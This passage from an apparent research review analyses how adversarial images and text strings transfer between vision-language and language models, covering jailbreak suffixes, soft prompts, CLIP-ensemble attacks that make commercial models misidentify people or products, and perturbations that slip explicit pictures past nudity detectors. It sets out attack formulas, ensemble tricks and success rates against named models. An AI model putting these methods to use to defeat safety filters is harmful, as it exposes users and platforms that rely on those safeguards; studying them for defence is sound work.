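$$256^{786{,}432} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

With so many possible images to choose from, an attacker may find one that exploits a separate weakness in each of eight models but no weakness that a ninth shares. This would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one. But the number of possible images can't by itself explain why the attacks fail to transfer. Attacks on ordinary classifiers often transfer, even though an attack with a budget of 8 can choose from up to 17 settings for each of 150,528 values, or about $10^{185{,}000}$ perturbations in all.

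Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out the existence of transferable images, since they used a fairly standard attack and lacked the computing power to try more elaborate ones.

### Images turned into tokens

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Chameleon, a model without a connector. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its developers trained it on images and text together from the start. The researchers did not limit how distorted their attack images could look.

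Images computed on Chameleon-7B made that model give harmful answers to up to 72.5% of 80 new requests. None of them worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, a model with a connector, they raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one more request out of 80. Text strings computed on Chameleon-7B raised LLaVA's rate to as much as 41.3%.

Some of these failures reveal little about differences between models. Turning an image into tokens involves a rounding step that blocks the gradient, so the researchers computed their attacks through a small network that approximates this step. With one version of the network, images that each targeted a single request succeeded 70% of the time when Chameleon-7B used the approximation, but never when it processed them normally. Images computed with another version still succeeded 47.5% of the time when the model processed them normally,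 so they provide a fairer test of transfer. They transferred no better, succeeding 0% of the time on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% on LLaVA.

Chameleon-30B was also an unusually difficult target. It refused 98.8% of the requests when not attacked, and the best text string worked on only 6.3% of them. The advantage of text over images was inconsistent. The string that reached 41.3% on LLaVA was computed on ten training requests, while one computed on twenty reached 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack.

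### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule to explain why text attacks seem to transfer better than image attacks. An attack on an input that all models receive in the same form can transfer, because models trained on similar data learn to respond to it in similar ways. An attack on a model's internal representation usually fails to transfer, because each model encodes the same information differently. It can transfer only under further conditions, such as when the two models' representations closely match.

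For example, suppose two models represent each photograph by the same two numbers, evidence for fur and evidence for wheels, and use the fur number as their "cat" score. One model stores the fur number first and the other stores it second, but both give every photograph the same score. If an attacker alters a photograph so that it contains more evidence for fur, both scores rise. If the attacker instead adds 1 directly to the first stored number in each model, the "cat" score rises by 1 in the model that stores fur first and doesn't change in the other.

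The proof by Gupta and colleagues generalises this example. Let $\phi(x)$ be a representation made up of $H$ numbers, and let $w$ be the weights that turn it into a score, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network transforms the representation by an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

The two transformations cancel, so the networks give the same score:

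$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

This is true of every input, including an altered one. Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Now the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and the second network's score changes by

$$\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

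The two effects are equal for every perturbation only if $w^{T}Q = w^{T}$, which an arbitrary matrix will almost never satisfy.

To see how much of the effect typically survives, suppose that $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. Under a Euclidean limit of ε, the best attack on the first network is $\delta = \varepsilon\, w / \|w\|$. The effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is

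$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. A cosine also determines how much of a small perturbation's effect carries over between two classifiers, but here the angle is random. Since $Qw$ points in a random direction, $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/H$. This gives

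$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{1}{H}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 4096}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2% of the effect on the first. Half the time, the attack even pushes the second network's score the wrong way.

This average falls slowly as representations grow, since it takes four times as many dimensions to halve it. The chance of a large effect falls much faster:

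$$\Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)\,t^2\Big)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion.

The proof describes an extreme case in which two networks respond identically to every possible input, so any attack on the input transfers. Separately trained models don't meet this condition, and many pixel attacks fail to transfer between classifiers even though both receive the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

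### Tests on four kinds of attack

Gupta and colleagues first tested the rule on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 CIFAR-10 images from one class and computed a single perturbation to make the classifiers assign all 20 to another class. When they added the perturbation to the images, it worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations computed for an internal layer and added there rarely transferred, and attacking up to seven classifiers at once didn't help. Perturbations of the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the classifiers' early representations are more alike.

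The limits on the size of the change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If these refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest limit allows a pixel value to change by about 64 steps out of 255. The test would then show that very visible changes to an image transfer between near-identical classifiers, which is a favourable case for the rule.

The researchers attacked language models with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers, like those the model uses to represent words, that the attacker inserts before the request. The lists needn't correspond to any actual words, so nobody could type them. The researchers computed soft prompts on eight language models and tried each on other models that use lists of the same length. These attacks overwhelmingly failed to transfer. Results also varied greatly between runs on the models used to compute the soft prompts, which Gupta and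 colleagues say limits their conclusions.

Soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. The researchers continued training a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three different data sets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were computed on. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

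A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models by which inputs each represents as similar. It was above 0.99 for the related versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. Rotating a model's representations changes the cosine but not CKA, so independent models with high CKA and low cosine come closest to the pair in the proof. The related versions have nearly the same weights and resemble each other in almost every way, so their results can't show that aligned representations alone are enough for transfer.

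The third test used strings of text on 16 vision-language models. The researchers computed each string on two models and tried it on the other 14. One string could succeed on up to 100% of requests for one model and 0% for another. Strings seemed to transfer better between models with the same language model, while a shared encoder made little or no difference. But the researchers gave the models no images, so the encoder and connector were not used. In effect, the test measured transfer between language models that had been trained further with images.

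In the last test, the researchers directly changed the list of numbers that a connector produces for an image, using only the gradient of the language model behind it. The changed list transferred to other vision-language models. They also compared the models' representations of 100 ordinary images. No two models had similar representations just after the connector, but models built on the same original language model had very similar ones in the language model's final layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the connector prevents ordinary image attacks from transferring. Their conclusion is consistent with the fact that attacks failed to transfer between one-stage and two-stage models.

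### Whether an image is a shared input

The rule's prediction seems wrong for images. Two vision-language models receive the same pixels, so an altered image should count as an attack on a shared input. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by treating text as the model's real input and an image as a disturbance of the language model's internal state, which they compare to a brain implant. Their proof doesn't establish this analogy.

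The proof in fact implies that different representations after the connector are not enough to explain why image attacks fail to transfer. Suppose two models have the same encoder, but the second model's connector produces a rotated version of the first's output, and the second language model has learned to use that version. Both models will then give the same answer for every image, altered or not, so an attack on the pixels will transfer perfectly. For an attack to fail to transfer, the models as a whole must also respond differently to the altered image.

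Images produced by an unlimited attack probably overfit to the attacked model, as many attacks on classifiers do. Training on ordinary pictures makes models respond to such pictures in similar ways, but it puts little constraint on how they respond to the strange images that an unlimited attack can produce. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this view, since it attributes poor transfer to overfitting and reports significantly better transfer from an attack designed to reduce overfitting.

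A better way of computing pixel attacks makes them transfer much more often, which suggests that they are not tied to each model's private representations. Other researchers have also found transferable images. Gupta and colleagues note that some of those attacks changed the meaning of the image, while others aimed at one particular output or at generally offensive text. They study a single image that overrides refusals across many requests, and they say it is unclear which of these differences matters most. There is fairly good evidence that models diverge at the connector, but this doesn't mean that an adversarial image can affect only one model.

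### The dispute over text strings

The contrast between text and images also depends on how well text attacks transfer between models, and the results conflict. The best-known positive result is from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used two to four small open models to compute meaningless strings of text, added the strings to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial models. The table shows the percentage of requests with which each model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

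| Commercial model in 2023 | No string | Best string from a single computation | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column assumes an attacker who can try several strings for each request. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. Even so, the strings transferred to most of these models far better than the images Schaeffer and colleagues later tested. Zou and colleagues saw signs of overfitting here too, since running the computation longer sometimes made a string transfer less well.

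Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tested the strings on 13 open models. They computed three strings for each combination of surrogates and reported the average, which reflects a typical attempt. The strings transferred to some models, such as Guanaco-7B, but not to others. On three models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Strings computed on either the 7-billion-weight or the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 did not work on the other.

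Meade and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training. Developers had trained the resistant models on comparisons between better and worse answers, while most of the others had only learned to imitate examples of good answers. Strings often failed even when the researchers computed them directly on the resistant models. On Llama 2 13B, such strings raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points. Low transfer to a model like this may reflect its general resistance to the attack rather than any difference from the surrogate.

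The two studies are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute only that the method finds transferable strings reliably, not that such strings exist. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on comparisons between answers, so such training does not always prevent transfer. GPT-3.5 was probably vulnerable partly because Vicuna, the main surrogate, had been trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT and so resembled GPT-3.5 more than most open models would.

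Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computed 10,000 adversarial strings on each of four open models. They measured how far each string moved a model's representation of a request away from the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Strings that moved it further were more likely to work on other requests to the same model. Similarity in meaning between two requests had little effect on whether a string that worked on one also worked on the other.

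Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two of the models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Strings computed on Llama, which is harder to mislead, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama. For strings transferred from Llama to Qwen, a larger shift in Qwen's representation again predicted success. Too few strings worked in the other direction to reveal any pattern.

A string can also fit the request it was computed for so closely that it works less often on others. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports that strings from less successful computations worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for more tightly fitted ones. Both figures are for one model, so they don't show that looser strings also transfer better between models. *AnchorRep* suggests that such broadly effective strings result from insufficient safety training rather than being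 unavoidable in language models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied a wider range of text attacks, including many that a person can read, such as role-play. They sent 10,329 known attacks to 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion weights, and collected ten answers to each. They also measured how similar two models' representations were by checking how often the same harmless requests were most alike in both. When the representations were very similar, an attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Some less similar pairs showed the same pattern, so similar representations favour transfer but don't seem to be necessary for it.

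To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models' representations became more similar, and attacks computed on the imitator worked better on the original, even though the imitator was never trained on the original's answers to harmful requests. Text is the clearest case of an input that all models share, yet how well text attacks transfer depends partly on the models' internal representations. The division Gupta and colleagues draw between shared inputs and private representations is therefore a matter of degree.

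## Attacks that change what a model sees

An attacker can change what a model sees in an image without changing how the model responds to what it sees. If a vision-language model's encoder represents a photograph of a dog as a cat, the model will describe a cat, and its safety training does not discourage this. Such images transfer between models much better than images that override refusals. They have fooled commercial models whose weights the attackers never saw, often enough to show that an attack does not always have to be tuned to its target.

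### Aiming at the encoder

The attacker needs two pictures: the source, which people will see, and a goal picture, which shows what the model should see instead. The surrogates are usually public CLIP encoders. CLIP is a training method that uses images and captions from the web and teaches an encoder to give an image and its caption similar representations. The attacker alters the source, within the perturbation budget, until the encoders represent it much as they represent the goal picture:

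$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\cos\big(f_k(T(x+\delta)),\, f_k(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is one of $n$ encoders, $t$ is the goal picture, and $T$ is a random transformation such as a crop or a change in brightness. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. CLIP also represents captions, so the goal can be a phrase instead of a picture.

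This formula doesn't include a language model, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the target model words its answers or, often, what the user will ask. But the attack works only if the target model's encoder responds to the altered image roughly as the surrogates do.

### The part that models share

A simple calculation shows why several surrogates help. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3 that points in an independent direction in each model. With 150,528 input values, independent directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so each gradient has a length of √10, or about 3.16, and the cosine between any two models' gradients is 0.10.

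An ensemble attack that follows the average of $n$ gradients keeps the whole shared part, while the private parts partly cancel and leave a remainder of length $3/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine between this average and the gradient of an unseen model is

$$\cos\varphi_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1+9/n}}$$

| Surrogates | Cosine with an unseen model | Cosine with each surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
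| 3 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For small perturbations, the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that carries over to another model. As the ensemble grows, the attack gets weaker on the surrogates and stronger on other models, until it works equally well on both. The cosine with an unseen model can't exceed 0.32, because that model also has a private part that can't be learned from the surrogates. Small gains can still decide whether the attack succeeds. If the unseen model changes its answer only when the attack has at least 15% of the white-box effect, the attack fails with one surrogate but succeeds with three.

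Random transformations do something similar with a single encoder. Shifting a picture by a few pixels moves each detail to a different place in the encoder's grid of patches, so the encoder and the shift together behave like a slightly different model. Averaging the gradient over many shifts, crops and brightness levels cancels the parts that depend on exact positions and values. This is easier than finding another encoder, but the weights stay the same, so the attack can still depend on their quirks.

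The private parts of real models aren't independent either. Suppose that 5 of the 9 units of squared length in the private part are common to all CLIP encoders, and the other 4 are specific to each encoder. However many CLIP encoders the attacker uses, the cosine with a model outside that family can't exceed $1/(\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{6})$, or 0.13. With another CLIP encoder, it can reach 0.77. In principle, a few surrogates of different kinds can help the attacker more than many similar ones.

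### From one surrogate to sixty-four

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, computed targeted attacks on up to 64 image classifiers and tested them on seven others, at a budget of 8. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log n + C$$

Every doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The cosine in the example above also rises fairly steadily, by 0.05 to 0.07 with each tripling up to 27 surrogates. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

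Liu and colleagues also prove that the loss on the whole population of models approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/n$ if the surrogates are independent draws from that population. For the cross-entropy loss, the remaining gap is about $D/2n$, where $D$ is the number of input values. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, the gap is about 1,176, while the losses they measured were roughly between 0 and 10. The theorem therefore describes far larger ensembles than anyone has used, and the support for the logarithmic rule comes from the experiments. Liu and colleagues treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence, because public classifiers trained on ImageNet are not independent draws.

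Plain averaging also stalled as the ensemble grew to 30 classifiers, because the averaged gradient shrank almost to nothing. This suggests that these classifiers' gradients have less in common than those of the models in the example, which fits the cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that other researchers had measured between the gradients of ImageNet classifiers in 2016. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with SSA-CWA, which looks for a perturbation close to a good solution for every surrogate and varies the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image as it searches.

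They then replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP encoders and attacked commercial models from late 2024. At a budget of 8, GPT-4o mentioned the attacker's chosen object in its description 22% of the time when the object was a car and 58% when it was a cat. At a budget of 16, those rates rose to 52% and 99%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 42% and 91%. An answer counted as a success if it mentioned the object at all, even if it described the rest of the image correctly. The perturbations looked more like the chosen object as the ensembles of classifiers grew.

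### An old method against the models of 2026

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, avoided new techniques to show how little an attacker needs. They attacked several public CLIP encoders at once, an approach that dates from 2016, using 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent with random transformations. They usually set the perturbation budget at 8. In May 2026 they reported results on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick.

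In their most systematic test, they took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one nine times, each time so that the encoders would represent it as a different one of the other nine people. They then asked four of the models who was in the picture, leaving out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because those two refuse to name people in photographs.

| Model | Named the intended person | Did not name the right person |
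|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

Guessing at random among so many possible names would give a rate near zero, so the first column is strong evidence of targeted transfer. The second column counts every answer other than the right name, including answers for photographs that the model could not have identified even without the attack. Swaps between people of the same gender worked better than other swaps, which suggests that the attack is easier when the two pictures already have something in common.

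At a budget of 4, the targeted rate was close to zero for all four models. More steps helped up to about 10,000. Beyond that, Gemini's rate fell slightly, possibly because the perturbation had begun to fit the CLIP encoders too closely.

The attack also worked on systems that don't produce text. Zhang and colleagues made 100 altered versions of ten explicit pictures so that the encoders would represent them as toys. Two commercial nudity detectors flagged all ten originals but none of the altered versions. In a shopping test, all the models recommended a well-known watch over a cheap one until the researchers altered the cheap watch's picture so that it resembled a luxury brand to them. All the models then recommended the cheap watch.

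The researchers also altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked models whether the events were real. The rate at which models called them fake ranged from 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (a Gemini image model). This result is harder to interpret because the alterations left visible noise. In a different test, models shown an original and its altered version side by side correctly identified the manipulated one by its noise. A model that calls a photograph fake may therefore be responding to real signs of tampering. Altering the same photographs to match an unrelated phrase would show how much the phrase "fake news" contributes.

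Text in an image is a serious obstacle to these attacks. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, presumably because the models could read the surrounding words. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not if the user asked what the article said about the person. For medicine packaging, they needed a perturbation budget of 32, which makes the changes plainly visible, and some answers still included the printed name.

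Even at a smaller budget of 8, the noise was apparent in some pictures, though barely noticeable in others. A long answer from the model may well reveal an attack that people might miss in the picture. For example, one model recommended a worn-out pair of unbranded shoes and praised the styling of the famous brand that the attackers had imitated.

### One encoder, three encoders and the choice of threshold

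Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested a more elaborate method, FRA-Attack, on 15 models in May 2026. They used three CLIP encoders and a budget of 16. Their method compares the two pictures partly by how the representation varies from patch to patch, because neighbouring patches otherwise repeat much of the same information. It also splits the gradient into coarse and fine patterns and multiplies each by

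$$(1-d)^{1.5}$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for a uniform change to 1 for the finest pattern. A pattern at 0.25 keeps 65% of its strength, one at 0.5 keeps 35%, and one at 0.75 keeps 12.5%. The idea is that the finest detail in a gradient mostly reflects the surrogate's own peculiarities.

This filter made a modest difference. Without it, the success rate fell from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. The surrogates mattered far more:

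| Attack | Encoders | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | One | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| M-Attack | Three | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | One | 7.0% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Three | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | One | 6.0% | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| FRA-Attack | Three | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |

M-Attack-V2 is Zhao and colleagues' method, whose images people detected 42% of the time at this budget. The figures for three encoders come from 1,000 image pairs. The figures for one encoder are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100, but the gap is much too large to be sampling error.

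The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more encoders, because the single surrogate was a small one, ViT-B/16, while the set of three includes a much larger encoder that might produce more transferable attacks by itself. Researchers would have to test each encoder alone to separate the effect of the number of encoders from the effect of which ones are used.

Success here depends on a judge. The target model describes both the altered image and the goal picture, and GPT-4o scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The main results count any score above 0.5. FRA-Attack's success rate changes greatly with this threshold:

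| Score required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The judge's instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or omit details, 0.8 to 0.9 to closely related descriptions, and 1.0 to nearly identical ones. The 44.5% therefore measures how often GPT-5.4 described roughly the intended subject, and the 3.8% measures how often it described almost the whole intended scene. An attacker who wants a model to see a dog needs only the rough match. The stricter threshold may also be unfair, because two descriptions of the same unaltered picture could easily score below 0.9.

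The 0.3 threshold is a weak but meaningful standard for GPT-5.4, since four ineffective attacks reached it only 3% to 9% of the time. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the same four attacks reached it 54% to 68% of the time, so reaching it there is little evidence that an attack worked. A check without a judge gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues extracted up to three key nouns from the description of each goal picture. GPT-5.4's description of the altered image contained at least one of them 73% of the time, and all of them 20% of the time.

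The judge and the choice of goals may also help explain a conflict with the work on scaling. When Yuan and colleagues ran SSA-CWA on 100 pairs, it never scored above 0.5 on any of six commercial models. Liu and colleagues had used the same algorithm to make GPT-4o mention a cat 99% of the time. They had required only a mention and used single common objects as goals, while Yuan and colleagues drew theirs from a varied collection of everyday scenes. Liu and colleagues had also used 12 encoders and older target models, which could also contribute to the difference.

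Turning on reasoning mode offered almost no protection. The attacks' success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. One would expect this if the error arises before the model begins to reason about the image.

Averaged over three commercial models, the success rate was 4.0% at a budget of 4, 28.3% at 8, 60.0% at 16 and 80.0% at 32, so the highest published rates come from changes that people have a fair chance of noticing. The perturbations still depend on fine detail. After a slight blur, in which each pixel kept about 62% of its own value and took the rest from its neighbours, the attack succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6.

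### Models tested in August 2026

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) reports attacks on five commercial models. The team tested the models in August, again using a budget of 16 and 1,000 pairs of pictures, and counted a similarity score of at least 0.5 as a success. The table compares their attack with the two strongest earlier ones.

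| Model | Jia and colleagues | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% | 55.3% |

The attack's surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the DINOv2 encoder (trained on images without captions), and a small open vision-language model. The attack matches the pictures both as wholes and in parts. To match parts, it sorts the patches of each picture into ten groups, pairs similar groups, and relaxes the matching where a group has no good counterpart. At every step, it also averages the gradient over five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance.

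Jia and colleagues tested how much these copies help, using 100 pairs and six slightly older commercial models. Without the copies, the average success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, and the rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 81% to 50%. Four other kinds of transformation, also with five copies each, helped less than changes in brightness and colour, so the choice of transformation matters as well as the number of copies. These 100 pairs were easier than the full set of 1,000, on which the complete attack averaged 75.0%, but every version of the attack was tested on the same 100.

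The researchers chose several settings, including the number of groups, by seeing what worked best on those six commercial models. The attack was therefore indirectly tuned to them to some extent, even though no perturbation used their gradients or answers. The five models tested in August are a cleaner test because the researchers didn't use them to choose the settings. The attack averaged 66.7% on those five.

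Good surrogates alone are not enough. With the same surrogates, budget and number of steps, two earlier methods, COA and AnyAttack, fooled each of the six older commercial models less than 1% of the time. The two extra surrogates also did not clearly help the older attacks. M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-5.4 37.9% of the time with the three CLIP encoders that Yuan and colleagues used, and 38.3% with the five used here. The original M-Attack went from 23.4% to 21.9%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and pairs of pictures, but it does not support the idea that a more varied ensemble automatically transfers better.

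An attack that uses varied surrogates may need a way to find what they agree on. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same five surrogates. For each internal layer, they measured the cosine between the gradient from that layer and the gradient from the whole ensemble's final representations. They matched the pictures at layers that ranked high on this measure, as well as at the final layer. Without this step, success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% in a test on 100 pairs.

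On the full 1,000 pairs, the attack by Wang and colleagues fooled GPT-4o 92.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 60.8% of the time. M-Attack's success rate fell further, from 68.1% to 23.0%. High rates from 2024 and 2025 therefore overstate how well the same methods work on newer OpenAI models. Success rates on other developers' models show no steady trend. The attack by Wang and colleagues worked more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6, and the attack by Jia and colleagues worked slightly more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

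### Content and steering

Attacks that change what a model sees can transfer well to other models even when developed against only three encoders. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight vision-language models at once and still could not steer a ninth. Zhang and colleagues propose that attacks causing misrecognition transfer because they change perceptual representations that models share. On this view, models encode a picture's content in similar ways, but the precise signal that would override a refusal differs from model to model.

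Training on ordinary pictures may explain the difference. It teaches every vision-language model to answer "cat" for many slightly different representations, so an attack on content can succeed by producing any of them. But it does little to make models respond alike to the strange images that override refusals.

In the calculation with shared and private parts, suppose that the shared part for steering has a length of only 0.1, while the private part still has a length of 3. Eight surrogates then give a cosine of about 0.003 with an unseen model, and no number of surrogates can give more than about 0.03. In these terms, the proposal is that the shared part is long for content and very short for steering. Success rates are consistent with that, but they don't measure either length.

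Zhang and colleagues are less clear about what models share, referring to "low-level" perceptual representations in one place and semantic concepts in another. Their images fit the second description better. When they optimised random noise to match a phrase about a well-known man smoking, the result contained a smoking figure and fragments of the words. Liu and colleagues also saw perturbations come to resemble the chosen object. A perturbation that transfers may therefore be partly a faint picture of what the attacker wants the model to see, which would also explain why it is hard to hide completely.

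Even within one system, the attack does not fool every component. After Zhang and colleagues altered the explicit pictures to pass as toys, three image-editing models accepted requests to turn most of them into cartoons, and the cartoons showed the original explicit content. The component that judged the request apparently responded to the goal picture, while the component that redrew the image followed the visible one. The shared encoding may be limited to components that classify or describe images.

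The proposal's biggest weakness is that the two kinds of attack differ in more than their goals. The successful attacks on content target encoders directly, use carefully chosen transformations and fit one perturbation to each pair of pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairly standard method to look for one image that would work for many harmful requests. Content attacks also fail when the method is poor, as COA and AnyAttack did with success rates below 1%. Researchers would have to pursue both goals with the same surrogates, transformations and budget to find out how much of the difference in success comes from the goal itself.

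## Whether limited transfer protects a deployed model

A company that keeps its model's weights secret might argue that it has little to fear from adversarial inputs:

1. Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the model's gradients.
2. Perturbations computed on other models seldom work on this one.
3. The model is therefore safe.

Limited transfer doesn't by itself protect a deployed model, because some attackers need only a few successes. A seller who uploads 1,000 altered pictures of banned goods, each with a 5% chance of passing the filter, can expect about 50 to get through. An attacker who can see the model's answers can also use them to craft an attack without access to its gradients.

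### Secret weights and public parts

A product can have secret weights and still contain a public model. Suppose a company passes every picture through a public encoder $e$ and trains only a small linear classifier of its own, with weights $w$, to score the result. For an altered picture $x'$ and a goal picture $t$, the two scores can differ by at most

$$|w \cdot e(x') - w \cdot e(t)| \le \|w\|\,\|e(x') - e(t)\|$$

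So if an attacker makes the encoder represent $x'$ almost exactly as it represents $t$, $x'$ gets almost the same score as $t$, even if the attacker knows nothing about $w$. The same file should work against every product that uses the encoder unchanged. If the encoder is trained further, the attack becomes less reliable, just as attack images for vision-language models lost some of their effect when the attacked model was trained for longer.

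For example, one entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers hardened against attack, adds new layers to a hardened classifier that was already public. In the leaderboard's standard test, which attacks a model directly, the new model kept 71.28% accuracy. When the evaluation also included perturbations computed on the original classifier, accuracy fell to 64.20%, slightly below the original's 66.56%. The added layers apparently made the model harder to attack through its own gradients but did not remove the weakness it inherited.

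Attacks computed on public CLIP encoders have succeeded against commercial models, but this doesn't prove that the models contain those encoders, and developers rarely say which ones they use. The same weakness also appears in quite different services. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked commercial vision-language models in 2026, altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match one of Elon Musk, and Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. A model that uses reverse image search to check a suspicious picture may therefore get a second wrong answer from the same perturbation.

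A model's weights may not stay secret. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2023) points out that attackers can reverse-engineer a model that runs on users' own devices. With enough money, they can also train a surrogate on labels produced by the target model.

### Query attacks

A query attack uses the target's answers in place of its gradient. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probabilities the model gives to its labels. Two queries are enough to estimate how fast the loss rises in a chosen direction $u$:

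$$u \cdot \nabla_x L \approx \frac{L(x+hu) - L(x-hu)}{2h}$$

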